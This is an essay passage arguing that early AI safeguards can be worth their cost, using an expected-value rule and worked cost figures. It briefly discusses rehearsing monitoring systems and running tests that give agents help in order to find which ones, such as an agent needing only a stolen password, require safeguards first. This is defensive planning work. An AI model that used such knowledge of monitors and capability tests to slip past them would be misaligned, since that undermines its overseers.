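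An early safety measure can be worth its cost even if it will probably turn out to be unnecessary, so the objection about wasted effort is weaker than it seems. Let C be the cost of preparing early, L the loss from being caught unprepared, and p the chance that the limit is removed before safeguards would otherwise be ready. Preparing early pays if p × L is greater than C. If C is $50 million and L is $1 billion, it pays whenever p is above 5 percent. A company that prepared for ten such limits, each with a 10 percent chance of being removed that early, would on average find nine of the measures unnecessary, but it would have spent $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

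Preparing for a hundred limits with a 1 percent chance each, however, would cost $5 billion and avoid the same expected loss of $1 billion, so the objection is right about a company that tries to guard against everything it can imagine. Recent forecasters have more often overestimated than underestimated how much limits would slow AI. That is a reason not to set p too low, but it doesn't show which limit will fall next.

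Developers can also reduce C. Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that a company can quickly add to its existing training methods, because powerful AI might arrive soon. A company can write and rehearse a monitoring system now, and take on the 20 percent overhead only when a model needs it. Tests that supply the agent with help can show where safeguards are needed first. The agent that needs only a stolen password should have safeguards ready, while safeguards for the one with three weak steps can probably wait until the next round of tests.
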